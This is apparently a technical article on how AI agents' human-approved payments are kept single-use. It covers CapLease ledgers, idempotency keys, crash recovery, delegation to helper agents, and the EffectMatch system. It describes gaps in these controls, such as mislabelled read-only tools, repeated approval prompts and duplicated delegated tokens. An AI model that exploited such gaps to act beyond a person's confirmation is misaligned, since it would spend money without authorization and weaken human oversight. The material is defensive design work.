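1. **Issued.** The issuer works out σ from the tool's trusted description and the complete arguments, and checks that the person's confirmation covers exactly that action. It then creates a record for this pair of action and confirmation, or retrieves the existing one, in a single transaction. The runtime receives an authenticated copy of the terms.
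2. **Prepared.** Before it sends anything, the runtime changes the slot from issued to prepared in one step, which only one program can complete. This step also produces the idempotency key.
3. **Committed.** The runtime sends the payment with the key. The service returns a receipt containing the same key, and the ledger checks the receipt before it marks the slot as committed.

The formula for the key is

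k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

where H is a hash function, ν is the record's identifier, j is the number of the slot, and ‖ means that the values are joined together. The time and the agent's wording play no direct part, so the key stays the same after a crash. It also survives a reworded call, provided the issuer recognises the new wording as the same action.

If the reply to the invoice payment gets lost, the slot stays in the prepared state. When the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record and doesn't grant another use. The runtime resends the payment with k, and the service returns its stored result, so the supplier receives the 500 dollars only once.

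A crash leads to the same procedure:

| When the runtime crashes | State of the slot | What the runtime does after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | Prepares the slot and sends the payment |
| After preparation, before sending | Prepared | Sends the payment with k |
| After the payment, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | Sends the payment with k and gets the stored result |
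| After saving the receipt | Committed | Nothing |

The runtime can't tell whether it crashed just before or just after the payment, but sending the payment with idempotency key k is right in both cases.

If the service ignores the key, or the key has expired, only the limit on effects fails. The ledger still shows one use, issued once and admitted once, while the supplier has 1,000 dollars. Before preparation, CapLease checks whether the approval has expired, but that wouldn't stop a later resend. An operator should therefore record when each slot became prepared and stop automatic resends before the service's retention period ends.

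The person can withdraw the approval only while the slot is in the issued state. After preparation, recovery continues with the existing key, so if the person cancels after hearing about a timeout, the runtime might still send a payment that had not gone out when they cancelled.

### How often do agents ask again?

Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of unclear outcome and three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 39.8% of them, the agent proposed an equivalent call again.

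| What made the outcome unclear | Runs with a repeated call |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These are repeated requests, and a repeated request becomes a second payment only if nothing stops it. Li's 0.5% rate for frontier models after a lost reply counts actions that took effect twice, and Li's agents could usually look up the action before repeating it. The models may also differ, since the paper's main text doesn't name the three families.

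An issuer that tracked only token identifiers created a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease created none for them, and it never blocked a legitimate first action.

The researchers then compared several protections in 282 scripted workflows. One is SUDP, a protocol in which a person signs a grant for one exact operation and a trusted program carries it out, so the agent never holds the password or key. The table shows how often each failure got through.

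| Protection | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for a spent approval | Same authorization used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server-side ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three other published tools check an agent's authority as it acts. They let through 1% to 11% of unauthorized first actions, but they let through every repeat.

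*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) requires a new signature for every grant, made over a one-time value that the trusted program has just created. If a person signs, a second grant requires a second prompt, so the 100% result for SUDP would mean that the person approved every repeat. The result applies more directly when software signs on the person's behalf, which SUDP also allows.

The server-side ledger uses the same records and three states as CapLease, but the runtime receives only a reference to the record instead of a copy of the terms. The ledger protects equally well, so the format of the token matters much less than the durable record behind it. A company that runs its own approval service could get the same protection from an ordinary database with the right uniqueness rules.

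Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. With a service that honoured the key, no spent approval became usable again and no action took effect twice. In a control test with a service that ignored the key, crashes between the effect and the receipt caused repeated actions. Approvals for two, five or ten uses stayed within their limits, and every permitted use remained available.

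These perfect scores mainly confirm that the code does what the design requires, since a uniqueness rule in a working database shouldn't fail. Most of the tests also reuse the same 282 actions. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for a payment.

### What the guarantee assumes

The ledger must never return to an earlier state. Suppose the service pays the supplier at 10:00 and an administrator later restores the ledger from a 9:55 backup, which has no record of the approval. If the agent presents the same confirmation again, the issuer creates a new record. If its identifier differs from the old one, so does its key, and the service pays again. Restoring a backup made between issue and preparation is less dangerous, because the record keeps its identifier and the runtime derives the same key. After a restore, the issuer could refuse all earlier confirmations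 until somebody compares them with the payment service's records.

The ledger has to be separate from the saved state that a harness restores after a crash. Otherwise, a restart could make a spent approval usable again.

The issuer must also recognise equivalent requests. Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of calls that have the same effect and 324 pairs that don't. With rules written for each tool, 0.9% of the equivalent pairs went unrecognised, compared with 13.9% without them. None of the pairs with different effects were given the same identity, but with only 324 pairs tested, the true rate could be around 1%.

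If a repeated payment request isn't recognised as a repeat, it still shouldn't cause a second payment without the person's knowledge, because their confirmation covers one particular action and the issuer refuses anything that doesn't match it. The agent may then ask the person to confirm the "new" payment, and the risk is that they approve it without realising it's a duplicate.

Each decision also needs one stable identifier. If the page creates a new identifier every time the person presses "approve", pressing twice because the page is slow counts as two confirmations, and the ledger permits two payments. Xu and colleagues require repeated answers to one prompt to return the same identifier. The approval software can ensure this by creating the identifier together with the prompt.

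Finally, the tool descriptions must be accurate. When the researchers gave a read-only label to tools that change something, 97% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action. A payment tool with that label would bypass the controls.

### Two wanted payments and two prompts for one

A person who wants to send the supplier two identical deposits can approve each one separately. The confirmations have different identifiers, so CapLease creates two records with two keys, and both deposits go through. The person can also give one approval for two uses.

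An approval for two uses limits the total but not the timing. Suppose it covers one deposit in May and one in June, and the reply to the May deposit gets lost. If the runtime treats the agent's next request as the second use, the supplier gets 1,000 dollars in May and the June deposit fails. This breaks none of the three limits. The runtime should settle any prepared slot before it opens another. Naming the month in each approval also works, because it makes the two deposits different actions.

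Other systems also let a person set the number of uses. Yu and colleagues suggest a single use for transactions and unlimited use for low-risk routines such as reading an inbox. Under the IETF draft *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an operator could let an agent buy a class of supplies up to a total price without approving each purchase. The draft requires a signed statement of the limits and a shared, durable record of spending. But a $5,000 ceiling wouldn't by itself stop a $500 payment from being made twice.

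A repeated prompt is harder to deal with. After the lost reply, the agent may ask the person for approval again instead of asking the issuer for a token. The person may assume the first attempt failed and approve the payment again. The ledger then holds two genuine confirmations for the same action, as it would if the person had wanted two deposits, and it permits both.

According to Santos-Grueiro, OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each approval decision to the identifier of one tool call and a fingerprint of its arguments. The agent can't use that decision for a different call, but repeating the call with a new identifier would presumably trigger another approval prompt.

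Kodathala and colleagues list merging duplicate approval requests as a defence against an agent that floods a person with prompts. Merging also helps here while the original prompt is still open. Once the person has answered it, the approval software should check whether a new request repeats an approved action whose outcome is unknown. If so, it can resume that payment instead of asking again. If it has to ask, the prompt should read something like "You approved this payment at 10:00, and it may already have gone through."

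### Handing the approval to another agent

An agent may pass the invoice to a helper agent that specialises in payments. If both can use the approval, each may pay the supplier 500 dollars. CapLease prevents this by creating a narrower authorization for the helper under the same record. This authorization can have a shorter lifetime or fewer uses, but it can't change the action or the confirmation. Creating it reserves part of the first agent's allowance, so if the approval is single-use, the first agent has no uses left.

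One approval could be spent twice even if each delegated token granted less than its parent. An IETF draft describes chains of such tokens, in which the last one covers a single transaction. If an agent gave two helpers a narrower token each, both tokens could permit the same 500-dollar payment, so a shared record has to count them together.

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, neither CapLease nor the server-side ledger allowed an extra use in 282 delegated actions, or when one helper delegated to another. A real service could still cause a duplicate if it ties idempotency keys to credentials, as dzbuild does. With such a service, all agents that might retry a payment need to send it through one shared credential.

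If a helper crashes while its slot is still in the issued state, the runtime can safely return the unused allowance to the first agent. After preparation, the payment may be under way, so the first agent has to continue with the same slot and key.

### EffectMatch: one use, tied to the state of the target

EffectMatch, a system from September 2026, treats an interrupted action more strictly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use the example of an application that approves changing an invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch handles the change in four steps:

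1. The application lists exactly which changes the action may leave behind. The runtime ties this list to the current state of the task, an expiry time and one particular execution.
2. Just before the first change, the runtime checks that the state is still the same and marks the right to act as used. If somebody has blocked the vendor since the approval, the runtime refuses.
3. The runtime makes the change inside a database transaction that it keeps open, and compares the result with the approved list. It commits the transaction only if they match.
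4. It saves the outcome, and later steps may begin only if that record shows an exact match.

The comparison can catch errors that a count of uses would miss. For example, the database might create a notification whenever an invoice becomes "paid". If the application didn't approve the notification, the runtime undoes both changes.

A payment through an outside company can't stay open in this way. The runtime builds the request from the approval, sends it, and then tries to read back the result. CapLease and EffectMatch differ most when something goes wrong at this point:

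| What happens | CapLease | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost | Resends the payment with the same key | Records the outcome as uncertain and stops |
| The runtime crashes after claiming the approval | Resumes with the same key | Leaves the approval spent |
| The agent asks again under the same approval | Finds the existing record | Finds the existing right, already spent |

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, also counts an attempt as a use. A failed tool call uses up the permit, and sending the same content under a new reference requires new approval. Such rules prevent automatic duplicates without relying on the service, but they leave more invoices unpaid.

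Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch in 20 runs with a lost response and a restart. It stopped every time and marked the outcome as uncertain, while two simpler methods sent the request again and caused a duplicate every time. When a used approval was presented again in another test, EffectMatch refused it in all 20 runs. With the single-use rule switched off, all 20 runs produced a duplicate.

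A larger comparison used 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, each run three times. When the researchers repeated one write in every run, 138 of 618 runs ended with wrong data under ordinary execution and none did with EffectMatch. In the other 480, the repeated write did not change the result, and EffectMatch let the run finish. All 618 runs without a fault also ended correctly.

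For these 206 tasks, the list of approved changes came from an earlier successful run. In a real application, developers would have to write the list before anything happens. Zhang and colleagues wrote it in advance for only twelve of these tasks and three database tasks, and EffectMatch rejected every wrong result in those tests too. The tests used scripted faults and simulated business services, so they don't show how often developers would get such a list wrong.

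Under the stricter rule, an interruption can block a task that has already saved the correct data. In 90 runs of a recovery test, the researchers stopped the process after it had saved that data but before it had saved the outcome. Every task stayed blocked because the restarted software found no record of success and didn't reconstruct one. Someone would have had to check each task before work could continue.

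Whether the runtime should resend the invoice payment request depends on the payment service. If the service supports idempotency keys and still has this one on record, resending is safe and gets the supplier paid without another prompt. If it ignores keys, the runtime should stop, because resending could pay the supplier twice. EffectMatch then requires a new approval for any further attempt, and the person can decide sensibly only if the prompt warns them that the first payment may have gone through.
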